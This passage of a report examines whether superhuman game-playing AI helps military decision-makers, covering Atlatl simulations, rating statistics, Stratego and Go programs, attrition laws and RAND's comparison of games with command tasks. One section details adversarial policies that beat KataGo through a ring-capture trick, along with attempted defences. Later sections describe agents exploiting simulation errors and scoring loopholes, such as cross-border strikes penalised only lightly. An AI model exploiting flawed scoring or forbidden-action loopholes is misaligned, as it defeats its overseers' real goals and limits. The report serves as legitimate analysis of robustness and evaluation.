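# Does superhuman game performance show that an AI is useful to decision-makers?

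## Game victories and what planners and commanders need

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and many other games, and armed forces have followed these victories with interest. In strategy games, as in war, each side makes decisions while its opponent does the same, so a program that beats the best players might also help a military staff to plan. Winning games and helping staff are separate claims, and this report uses a different term for each. *Superhuman performance* means beating the strongest available human players at a stated game under stated conditions. *Operational usefulness* means that real decisions, or the plans and outcomes that follow from them, are better when people have the system.

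Scotty Black, a Marine Corps lieutenant colonel, wrote in *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, that an AI which wins games or surpasses people is "just the start" of showing that AI has insight to offer wargamers, planners and military leaders. Few people would dispute Black's point that winning is not enough. Black was citing a Breaking Defense news story, *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020), about Gamebreaker, a one-million-dollar project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The story went further and called winning an "essential first step", because people need to know that an algorithm is competent before they trust its battle plan. That is reasonable for a program that proposes whole plans, but it does not hold for every aid. Software that warns a staff that its trucks will run out of fuel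 on the second day is useful even if it has never won a game.

### The case for building strong players

Black and the computer scientist Christian Darken, who supervised the dissertation, still build game-playing agents because they expect strong agents to become the basis of later decision aids. A *decision aid* is a system that gives options, forecasts, warnings or assessments to the person who makes the decision. In a paper for a NATO symposium, Black and Darken (2024) predict that aids built on such agents will be more accurate, faster and more agile than the tools staffs have used so far. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) write that the eventual goal is an agent of superhuman strength that serves as an "AI advisor" to military planners.

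Black and Darken start from the limits of the simulations and planners that staffs already have. Computer opponents in military simulations mostly follow scripts, so they respond poorly to situations the scriptwriter did not foresee. Human planners also overlook possibilities. Black and Darken quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would not occur to them. Officers with the same schooling and careers are likely to overlook the same things, and an agent that learned in a simulation does not share that background. Staffs also spend most of their effort on their own side's plans and little on how a thinking enemy would respond. An agent that plays the enemy's side well could show them some of those responses.

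Anyone who compares plans by simulating them needs competent play on both sides, because almost any plan looks good against a simulated enemy that blunders. This is probably the best reason for wanting strong agents, since it does not depend on machines having original ideas. The other claimed benefits are predictions, because Black's experiments measured the scores that agents earned in a simulation, and no planner took advice from an agent.

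### Wargames, simulations and trained players

A *wargame* is a representation of conflict in which people make decisions and face their consequences, without moving real forces. It may be played with counters on a board or on something close to a video game. A *combat simulation* is a computer model that calculates the results of military actions. Wargames often use one to work out the results of players' decisions, but a simulation can also run without human players. Black argues that for some purposes a capable AI can replace a player and the exercise is still a wargame. The distinction still matters because a result from a simulation played only by machines contains no evidence about human decisions.

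Black and Darken work with a simulation called Atlatl, developed at the Naval Postgraduate School and deliberately simple. Its map consists of hexagons, and the two sides, blue and red, take turns. One of their early set-ups makes a convenient example: a board of ten by ten hexagons, two to four units a side, one city, and thirty phases of play. Each unit starts with 100 points of strength. Infantry can move one hexagon at a time and attack only a neighbour. A unit that falls below 50 points leaves the board. In the scoring that Black used for the dissertation, the result is

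score = (blue's city points + blue's combat points) − (red's city points + red's combat points).

A side gains one combat point for each point of damage it does, plus the remaining strength of any unit it forces off the board, so destroying a fresh unit is worth 100 points in total. A side also gains 24 points for each phase in which it controls a lone city. Researchers can change these values.

How does a program learn to win such a battle? In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each turn it receives the current state of the board, *s*, takes an action, *a*, and collects a reward, *r*, which here might be the change in score. The rule by which it chooses is its *policy*, written π(*s*, *a*): the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of the long-run total

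r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With a low γ the agent takes whatever damage it can inflict this turn. With a high γ it may march past a tempting target to reach the city early, because the payments add up.

In the oldest methods, the agent keeps a table with one value for every pair of state and action. This quickly becomes impractical, because eight distinct units on a hundred hexagons, one to a hexagon, can be arranged in about 7.5 quadrillion ways, even ignoring their remaining strength. Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, which estimates values or probabilities for new positions based on training with similar ones. The trained network returns a move for a given board, but it contains no written plan or list of reasons.

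The agent also needs an opponent. A programmer can script one, or the agent can train by *self-play*, against copies or earlier versions of itself. In self-play, the opponent improves as the agent does, and nobody has to collect examples of expert human play. However, the agent meets only the kinds of opponent that the training process happens to produce.

### What a staff does with a problem

Military planners have to define the problem themselves, without the fixed board and score of a game. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out the sequence that a headquarters follows. The staff frames the problem and analyses the mission, and the commander gives guidance. The staff then develops several *courses of action*, which are candidate plans, such as crossing a river at the northern bridge by night, or feinting there and crossing in the south. Officers analyse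 each one, partly by wargaming it, then compare the remaining options and their risks. The commander decides, and the staff turns the decision into a full plan. The commander and staff keep revising that plan as circumstances change and the adversary responds.

Most officers in this sequence are advisers. According to a handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members look for information in their own functional areas, assess how it affects the courses of action, and build it into their recommendations. The center also warns that when staffs do not know the steps well, their early mistakes do more harm as planning continues. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a commercial summary of US practice, describes the product as a set of available courses of action with their probable outcomes, costs and risks.

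Game-playing covers only part of military planning. In Atlatl, the designer has already framed the problem, defined success and listed the legal moves. An agent that wins has shown that it can find good actions within that frame. Developing and wargaming courses of action look much like this task, but planners must also frame the problem and analyse the mission, which the game does not test. An error in either can make excellent play worthless.

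A commander with a competent staff will get a plan without an AI aid, so the aid has to add something. It might offer an option that nobody in the headquarters had thought of, which is what Black and Darken hope for most. It might also give a better view of risk, especially of what the enemy could do in reply. The commander also needs reasons. Black draws on Knack and Powell, whose British study of AI in wargaming sought systems that people can understand and trust as well as systems that scale. A staff officer who recommends a night crossing has to explain why, and the program's high rating is a poor explanation when lives depend on the plan.

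Speed is the need that a trained agent meets most easily, because its network returns a move in moments. Training takes longer. Black and Darken planned for a few days on a Defense Department high-performance computer. An agent is therefore fast as long as the situation resembles its training, but much slower if the staff has to rebuild the simulation and retrain the agent.

DARPA's *DISCORD* programme, which invited proposals in May 2026, also departs from the game model. It aims to combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and give commanders a portfolio of strategies that differ in kind, rather than a single optimised answer. The commander can then use judgement to choose among them, and an adversary will find the choice harder to predict. Winning a game takes only one good line of play, and training an agent only to raise its score does not particularly encourage it to produce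 several distinct strategies or show where each would fail.

### From a win to a useful aid

Suppose that an agent wins the one-city battle and a brigade staff has to plan the capture of a real town. The win helps the staff only if the agent's strength is real, the game matches the problem, someone can extract what the agent has learned, and the staff uses it well. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones did (an invented figure), all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time.

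How much a victory shows depends heavily on the opponent. Atlatl comes with a scripted player called Pass-Agg, which adds up the strength of both sides, advances when its own side is level or ahead, and otherwise heads for the nearest city. An agent that trains against this script can learn to win by occupying the city and waiting, because the script always advances when forces are equal. Such wins show only that the agent has learned to exploit one script. Starting positions matter too, since Atlatl can replay a fixed set of them and an agent may do well on ten familiar openings without being much good at the game. Black did not manage to train a higher-level "manager" agent to surpass the script when every game began from a new position. To be useful to the brigade, the agent would have to win from unfamiliar starts and keep winning against capable people who have studied its habits.

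However strong the agent is, it is strong at collecting Atlatl points, so its choices depend on how the game weighs losses against cities. Losing a fresh unit subtracts 100 points, and five phases in the city add 120. An agent that gives up a whole unit to enter the city five phases sooner has therefore played correctly, but a brigade commander who needs that company for the next town would call it a disaster. More training cannot fix bad scoring, because a stronger agent only exploits it more thoroughly. Black ran into a mild version of this problem. The best layered agents in the final experiment were those that gave priority to cities, and Black concluded that the combat model and the scoring have to fit the behaviour one wants.

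Because an AI that wins one game might not win another, DARPA (2020) had each Gamebreaker team name two games, so that the AI that broke the first could be tested on the second. Aurora Flight Sciences and MIT, for example, chose StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, and a football simulator. Success on both would show that a method carries over between games, but not that either game resembles a campaign. DARPA's larger hope was that, once its military simulations matured, an agent like AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could search them for the best strategies and tactics. It added that such simulations did not yet exist. To use an agent this way, the brigade would need a simulation in which this town, this enemy and this commander's priorities behave roughly as they do in reality.

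Even a strong agent in a faithful simulation outputs only moves. The Atlatl agent receives the board as a stack of number grids, one for each kind of information, such as terrain or unit type, and returns an action for the unit whose turn it is. A staff can't brief that to a commander, so somebody has to turn thousands of such moves into a statement like "hold the junction until the second company is across, because the enemy attacks whenever the forces look level". The statement has to match what the agent does and be general enough to still apply when the weather changes. Stating the reason can also show that the advice depends on how the game's enemy behaves. If it works because the enemy *always* attacks when the forces are level, the staff has learned about Pass-Agg and can discard the advice. Joshua Bernstein of Northrop Grumman, one of the Gamebreaker contractors, told Breaking Defense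 that the purpose was for the AI to find asymmetric conditions and then communicate them to people such as military planners. Winning the game is evidence only that the AI can find such conditions, and communicating them takes separate engineering.

Finally, an agent's usefulness depends on how people respond to its advice. A tired operations officer may accept the agent's suggestion because it beat three colonels last month, even though tonight's problem is very different from anything it trained on. Another may reject the suggestion because it looks strange, though one would expect that of an option nobody had thought of. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and an agent's record against other players is little evidence of whether a staff can tell the difference. The measure that counts is *augmentation*, the performance of people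 with the aid minus that of people without it. For the brigade, measuring it means giving comparable staffs the same town and deadline, some with the agent and some without, and comparing their plans.

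## How playing strength is measured

The simplest measure of an agent's playing strength is its *win rate*, the share of games it wins, with a draw usually counting as half a win. A win rate means little without the number of games it is based on.

### Short matches and long ratings

Suppose an agent beats a champion 5–0, as an AI beat a human fighter pilot in simulated combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020. If the agent's true chance of winning a game is *p*, and the games are independent, it wins all five with probability *p*⁵. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any *p* that would make a sweep less than 2.5 per cent likely. Solving *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives a lower bound of about 48 per cent, so the sweep does not quite rule out that the agent is slightly weaker. A one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5 per cent risk of error at the lower end, is about 55 per cent. By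 that bound the agent is probably better, but its true win rate could be 60 per cent or 99 per cent. It would need about 35 straight wins to raise the lower bound of the two-sided interval to 90 per cent.

Few champions will sit through that many games, so competitive games usually rely on ratings, which pool results against many opponents. The best known is the *Elo rating*, which chess uses. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

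E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score, E, of 0.5. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead has 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game the system adds K × (S − E) to a player's rating, where S is the actual result (1, ½ or 0) and K sets how fast ratings change. With K at 10, a player gains 5 points for beating an equal and less than 1 point for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

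A game-playing agent's win rate depends on its opponents. In the online game Generals.io, two players raise armies on a grid, see only the cells near their own, and try to capture each other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran one fixed version of their agent on the public ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 per cent. That figure is an average over all the opponents the site's matchmaker assigned. Against the strongest band of human players, the agent won about 70 per cent.

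Straka and colleagues also recomputed everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. With K at 10, the agent led the next player by 154 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 71 per cent. They estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that some other player's rating was at least as high. With K at 40, the lead was still 156 points, but that chance rose to 25 per cent, because a rating that moves this fast reflects only the last ten or so games and is therefore noisy.

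The direct matches are easier to interpret. The agent beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top-rated human by 32 to 18. The second score is a 64 per cent win rate over 50 games, with a one-sided lower bound of only 51 per cent. But the ratings and the matches agree, and together they are good evidence that the agent is superhuman at the two-player game.

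### The conditions of a match

A score also depends on what each side may see and do. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each. That version saw the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it, and players complained about its bursts of rapid, precise actions. In a live game the following month, one of the same professionals beat a version that had to use the camera. A later version, which also used the camera and had a tighter limit on how fast it could act, reached Grandmaster, the top league of the public ladder. This was a fairer test than the 5–0 matches, but it did not show that AlphaStar could beat the best player in the world.

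OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Dota 2 has more than a hundred playable heroes, each with its own abilities, but the match allowed only 17, so the champions could not use many of the combinations they knew. Two games are also too few to measure playing strength precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for OpenAI Five's chance of winning a game against the champions extends down to about 16 per cent.

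Since those two programs, researchers have moved on to games that hide far more information from players. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and opponents learn a piece's rank only when it fights. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on the largest online Stratego site. The best humans remained ahead, although DeepNash won 84 per cent of its games against the site's human experts, according to *Stratego Master*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

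That changed in 2025, when *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues) described Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learns by self-play, and a second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many likely arrangements of those pieces, plays each candidate move forward under every arrangement, and averages the predicted results. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did best and draws its move at random from the adjusted probabilities, because a Stratego player whose moves reveal their pieces soon loses.

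The match conditions favoured the human. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games over three weeks, with time to prepare between them. He knew that the program would not adapt, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, an effective win rate of 85 per cent. DeepNash had almost the same rate, 84 per cent, but it played a range of experts, while Niemeijer is the most decorated player in the game's history.

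Excluding draws, an evenly matched player would win at least 15 of 16 games about once in 3,900 attempts. Sokota and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes the games were independent, but Niemeijer was learning from one to the next. That learning should have helped Niemeijer, so the result is probably stronger than the calculation suggests. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

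The same techniques beat three multiple-time world champions at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. They also set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, though neither test was against top human players. Hidden information is therefore no longer the barrier it was a few years ago. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems, if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator of them.

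### When strength does not form a ladder

Elo assumes that players stand on one scale, so anyone who beats the champion should also beat the people the champion beats. This assumption fails when strength is *non-transitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays scissors and a third always plays paper. Over a long tournament all three earn the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the result of each is certain.

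Real games are rarely so extreme, but ratings can still mislead in milder ways. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego, partly because random play makes the margin between two players smaller than their results against a third would predict.

A different measure looks for the worst case. The *exploitability* of a fixed policy π is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against it:

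exploitability(π) = (best opponent's expected payoff against π) − (value of the game)

The value of the game is the opponent's payoff if both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, that value is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly has an exploitability of 0.25. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces exploitability to 0, so the player can't be beaten in the long run, but doesn't beat anybody either. Against an opponent who usually plays scissors, always playing rock scores far more than this even mix. A good record against known opponents and safety against unknown ones are therefore separate properties.

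An agent's overall win rate is an average that weights each type of opponent by how often the agent met it. A type it never met has no weight, so the win rate is the same whether the agent would beat that type or lose to it every time. Playing ten thousand more games against the usual opponents would make the estimate of this average more precise, but it would not reveal whether the agent has such a weakness.

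Self-play offered some hope of dealing with the problem. Idealised forms of it provably converge on play that nobody can exploit, and some researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, but researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular program. If the opponent succeeds, the program is at least as exploitable as those results show.

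### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available, and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat that copy. In ordinary self-play, a program looks ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary instead queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more deeply.

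The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo, which played without search, by inducing it to pass when the computer rules gave the adversary more points. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits a move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat it in about 97 per cent of games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent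 of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, an amount that is large for a hobbyist but not for a state.

People could copy the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same idea against several other leading Go programs. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing against KataGo and studying with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody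 who had found the weakness before. Public use was a weak test because people who want to improve at Go do not normally play in this strange way.

When an AI serves as an adviser, its false confidence may matter more than the loss. An amateur looking at the board could have seen that the ring was in danger, so a person who makes the final decision has some chance of catching the error. That chance is smaller if the screen shows a 99 per cent probability of success and the person has learned to trust it.

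### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against one of these versions, and it recovered to a 47 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

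Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and added two of their own. In the first, they trained a defender against the latest adversary, then a new adversary against that defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design had caused the failure to recognise large rings, the transformer should have fixed it.

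The table gives the win rates of the ring-building adversaries. The researchers trained or retrained an adversary for each of the three defences.

| Go program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same version | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
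| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defender in the arms race learned to beat the attacks it had already faced, and the last one lost only a few per cent of games to earlier adversaries. It was still vulnerable to variations that a human would barely notice, such as a ring of a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring that worked against KataGo's official version from the end of 2023. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, well above the number KataGo needs to be superhuman, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

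The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. A fresh adversary with less than 5 per cent of the arms-race defender's training computation won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack is much easier than defending against an opponent who keeps looking for new ones. Changing the network did not help, so they suspect the problem is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or that aim directly at unexploitable play, may do better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually vulnerable.

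The results in Stratego and Generals.io do not settle this question. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a flaw in Ataraxos, while the ring adversary trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor. A champion's failure to find a weakness in three weeks is some evidence that any weakness is not obvious, but KataGo had passed a far longer test of that kind. Straka and colleagues base their claim on ladder standings, ratings and results against people and existing bots. None of these involves searching for the opponent that would do the agent most harm, which a military enemy would try to become.

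### Agents in a combat simulation

Black ran 100,000 games in Atlatl for each agent in each setting, far more than a five-game match and enough to estimate the agent's average score to within a few points. But the opponent was always Pass-Agg, a script the learning agents had also trained against, so the averages measure only how well each agent plays against that script.

Black compared a learning agent that saw every hexagon on the board in full with one that saw its surroundings in detail and a compressed summary of everything further away. Every game began from a new random position, on boards from three by three to twelve by twelve. The agent with the full view did worse than the script, Pass-Agg, at every size. The agent with the local view averaged 225 points on a five-by-five board, where Pass-Agg, playing blue against itself, averaged 124. On a six-by-six board the script was ahead,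 by 125 to 88, and at twelve by twelve it averaged 129 while the learning agent averaged −909. All the agents had the same training budget, so more computing might have changed the board size at which the script overtook the local-view agent, but the trend is discouraging for anyone who hopes to go from a toy board to a campaign.

Black had more success by combining agents. For each of eight behaviours, four scripted and four learned, Black trained a network to predict the final score if blue followed that behaviour for the rest of the game. At every move, the combined agent used the behaviour with the highest predicted score. It averaged 131 points on a five-by-five board, against 80 for the best single behaviour. Some of the behaviours it used were poor overall but apparently useful in particular situations. However, the predictions were all for games in which red played Pass-Agg. Against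 a different enemy, they could be wrong, and the agent might switch to the wrong behaviour.

The most ambitious design was a three-level hierarchy meant for 20-by-20 boards. A "commander" agent assigned areas to "managers", the managers set objectives within those areas, and "operators" moved the units. Earlier two-level versions, in which a learned manager directed scripted units, had beaten both scripts and learning agents working alone, but those tests cycled through only ten starting positions. With the third level, the larger board and new starting positions in every game, Black found no improvement over the alternatives.

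Black suggests several possible causes but doesn't establish which one mattered. A poor order from the commander can put a manager in a situation unlike any in its training, and the manager can then pass poor orders to the operators. Managers also chose objectives from nine areas instead of the previous 49, and Black had tuned the parts separately without retuning them together. A real headquarters has similar problems, but its subordinates can tell their commander when an order makes no sense.

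These comparisons matched programs against another program, so even the best scores cannot show superhuman play. Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that no AI agent had yet been shown to outperform humans in wargaming generally. Atlatl can run without graphics or human players, which makes a further useful test fairly easy. Before asking any officer to take the best blue agent's advice, a researcher could freeze that agent and train a red one solely to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

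## How far the game matches the real problem

A plan that wins in a simulation is good if the simulation has the right rules for turning actions into results, gives each side the right information, and scores the outcome as the commander would. These conditions always hold in chess, because a program trains on the same game that it later plays. A combat simulation is only an estimate of combat, and an agent that plays millions of games in it will find errors in that estimate as readily as good tactics. If exploiting an error raises the score, training reinforces that behavior and the agent's win rate goes up.

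### Two laws of attrition

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published some of the oldest rules for calculating combat losses. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting, all equally effective, and let *k* be a constant that sets the pace of losses.

Lanchester's *square law* describes aimed fire. Every unit can see the enemy and picks a new target as soon as it destroys the last one, so a side's rate of loss depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

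dB/dt = −kR and dR/dt = −kB

Dividing one equation by the other gives B dB = R dR, which means that B² − R² stays the same throughout the fight.

The *linear law* describes fire into an area where the shooters know the enemy is but cannot see individual targets. The same number of shells does more damage when there are more targets in the area, so the rate of loss depends on both numbers:

dB/dt = −kRB and dR/dt = −kBR

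The two rates are equal, so the sides lose one unit for one and B − R stays the same.

Now suppose Blue has 100 units and Red has two separated groups of 70. An agent playing Blue proposes to fight the groups one at a time. Under the square law, the first fight leaves Blue with √(100² − 70²), or about 71 units, and the second leaves it with √(5,100 − 4,900), or about 14. Blue wins although Red outnumbers it 140 to 100. If the two Red groups had joined first, Red would have won with about 98 units left.

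Under the linear law, the same plan leaves Blue with 30 units after the first fight. The second Red group then destroys those 30 and has 40 left. Red would also have 40 left if its groups had fought together, so under this law Blue gains nothing by fighting them separately.

An agent that trains under the square law will learn to seek out divided enemies. Its advice will sound like sensible military doctrine, but it depends on the assumption that shooters can see their targets, which winning in the simulation cannot test. The staff has to judge which law is closer to the fight it expects. Tanks with a clear view across open desert are closer to the square law, while artillery shelling a wood is closer to the linear one, and many battles contain some of each. Specialists have not agreed on how to handle this. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, complained that people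 too often used labels such as "Lanchester models" as litmus tests instead of discussing what the models should contain.

### Models on a base of sand

Two of those three had already criticised military models much more broadly. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper for the Pentagon from the research organisation RAND, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Defense Department's approach to combat modelling "fatally flawed". Both had built and used such models. They thought the department focused too much on faster computers and networks and too little on whether the models were right.

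Their main complaint about content was that ground-combat simulations calculated attrition in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes hidden in the data. History suggests that these factors do much to decide wars. Some large exercises used wargames that gave each hexagon of the map the average features of its terrain, and officers "learned" that certain regions were impenetrable when they were not. An agent trained in such a game would learn to leave those regions unguarded. Other games understated the effects of surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks, so officers learned that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. An agent would have learned the same, because it was true in the game.

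The models also tended to give the enemy Western habits. Major exercises typically capped the speed of Soviet attacks at figures that Western officers found plausible, even though Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. In the exercise, Blue could therefore safely plan for more time than it might have had in a real war. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most available models dealt almost exclusively with American and allied defence.

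This evidence is 35 years old and the models have changed since, but the argument continues. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) repeated the criticism and traced it to a 1975 RAND study that recommended moving talent from building models to collecting facts. Three analysts published a partial rebuttal in a professional journal in 2018.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work in the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, describe a present-day version of the problem in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. In simulations that model each ship and aircraft separately, programmers must specify how every enemy platform behaves in almost every situation it could meet. They often have to guess, and the guesses compound over thousands of platforms and several days of fighting. Players may then change a war plan to beat an enemy that exists only in the software.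 Compton and colleagues are writing about human players, but agents that train against a script, as Black's did against Pass-Agg, have the same problem.

### What each side knows

Blue's plan in the attrition example also depends on knowing that Red has two groups, where they are, and that the second will not march to help the first. If the simulation displays every Red unit, the agent can wait until the groups are furthest apart. It would also never learn to scout, because scouting uses up units and reveals nothing it cannot already see. A real staff might have only a six-hour-old drone picture of one group and a rumour about the other.

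Hiding some of the enemy's units makes the game more realistic but does not remove the problem. Ataraxos, the program that beat the Stratego champion, is not given the positions of the opponent's pieces, but it is given a full list of the 40 pieces. In war, the enemy may have a weapon or an ally that nobody listed in advance. Sensors also give false readings, some of which the enemy causes deliberately with decoys and jamming. An agent trained on clean data has had no practice in handling false reports.

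### What the score counts

A score has to put losses, time and political risk on one scale, and the choice of weights can decide which plan scores highest. In an invented example, three plans are each certain to capture a town. With an assault, the attacker takes one day and loses 30 units. With a siege, the attacker takes four days and loses 10. The third plan is to bomb the defenders' depots in a neighbouring country, which takes two days and five strikes across the border, and the attacker loses 12 units. Each plan starts with 100 points and loses one for every unit lost. The table varies the penalties for time and cross-border strikes.

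| Penalty per day | Penalty per cross-border strike | Assault | Siege | Bombing | Best plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 0 | 65 | 70 | 78 | Bombing |
| 5 | 3 | 65 | 70 | 63 | Siege |
| 10 | 3 | 60 | 50 | 53 | Assault |

The forces and the town are the same in every row. An agent that ignores escalation entirely, as in the first row, will recommend the plan most likely to widen the war.

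Some limits should be absolute. If the government has forbidden strikes across the border but the game only deducts three points for one, the agent scores higher by striking whenever that saves more than three units. The designer should instead make such strikes illegal moves, but this works only for limits that someone remembered to write down.

Counting only victories avoids the weights but creates a different mismatch. Scharre (2023) points out in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so it played conservatively once ahead. That is correct in Go, where a narrow win is as good as a wide one. In the attrition example, such a score would rate a win with 14 survivors the same as one with 50.

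Designers often also award points during the game, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent scored only on the final result learns slowly. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour the designer did not intend. They preferred to start their agents on easy tasks and make them gradually harder. This leaves the final score unchanged, but it still depends on that score being the right one.

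### RAND's comparison of games and command

Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much the games that made AI famous differ from the problems in a headquarters. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, they took ten games and test environments, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, and ten command-and-control processes, including planning air attacks, retargeting nuclear weapons and finding downed aircrew. They scored each from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics that make a problem difficult, using documents and experience for the games and interviews with serving officers for the military processes.

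Thirty per cent of the games' scores were above zero, compared with 93 per cent of the military processes' scores. The median game had 2.5 of the ten difficulties, and the median military process had nine. The averages below come from the individual scores that Walsh and colleagues published.

| Source of difficulty | Games | Command and control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast tempo | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Complexity | 1.9 | 1.8 |
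| Interlocking subproblems | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Incomplete information | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Chance in the results of actions | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Scarce data | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Noise and clutter | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| High stakes | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Changing environment | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Unclear goals | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The games match the military processes in complexity and exceed them in tempo, the two features for which game-playing AI is best known. They are far less demanding in data, noise, stakes and change. For example, a game supplies unlimited data because it is its own simulator, whereas the recovery of downed aircrew has no simulator and only dozens of past cases.

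The contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks in the headline figures, which count a score of 1 as fully present. Many of the military scores are 1s. If only scores of 2 or more count, the shares become 28 and 70 per cent. The sample also includes tic-tac-toe and a program that balances a pole, which nobody offers as evidence about war. A gap remains for the hardest games, but it is smaller. Poker and StarCraft II each had five of the ten difficulties, and bridge had six. The gap also varies by task. Planning the route of a cruise missile scored 2 or more on only four difficulties, because the planner mainly sets waypoints. Walsh and colleagues suggest starting with military problems that have fewer of the difficulties, or giving the AI only suitable parts of a larger problem.

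### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

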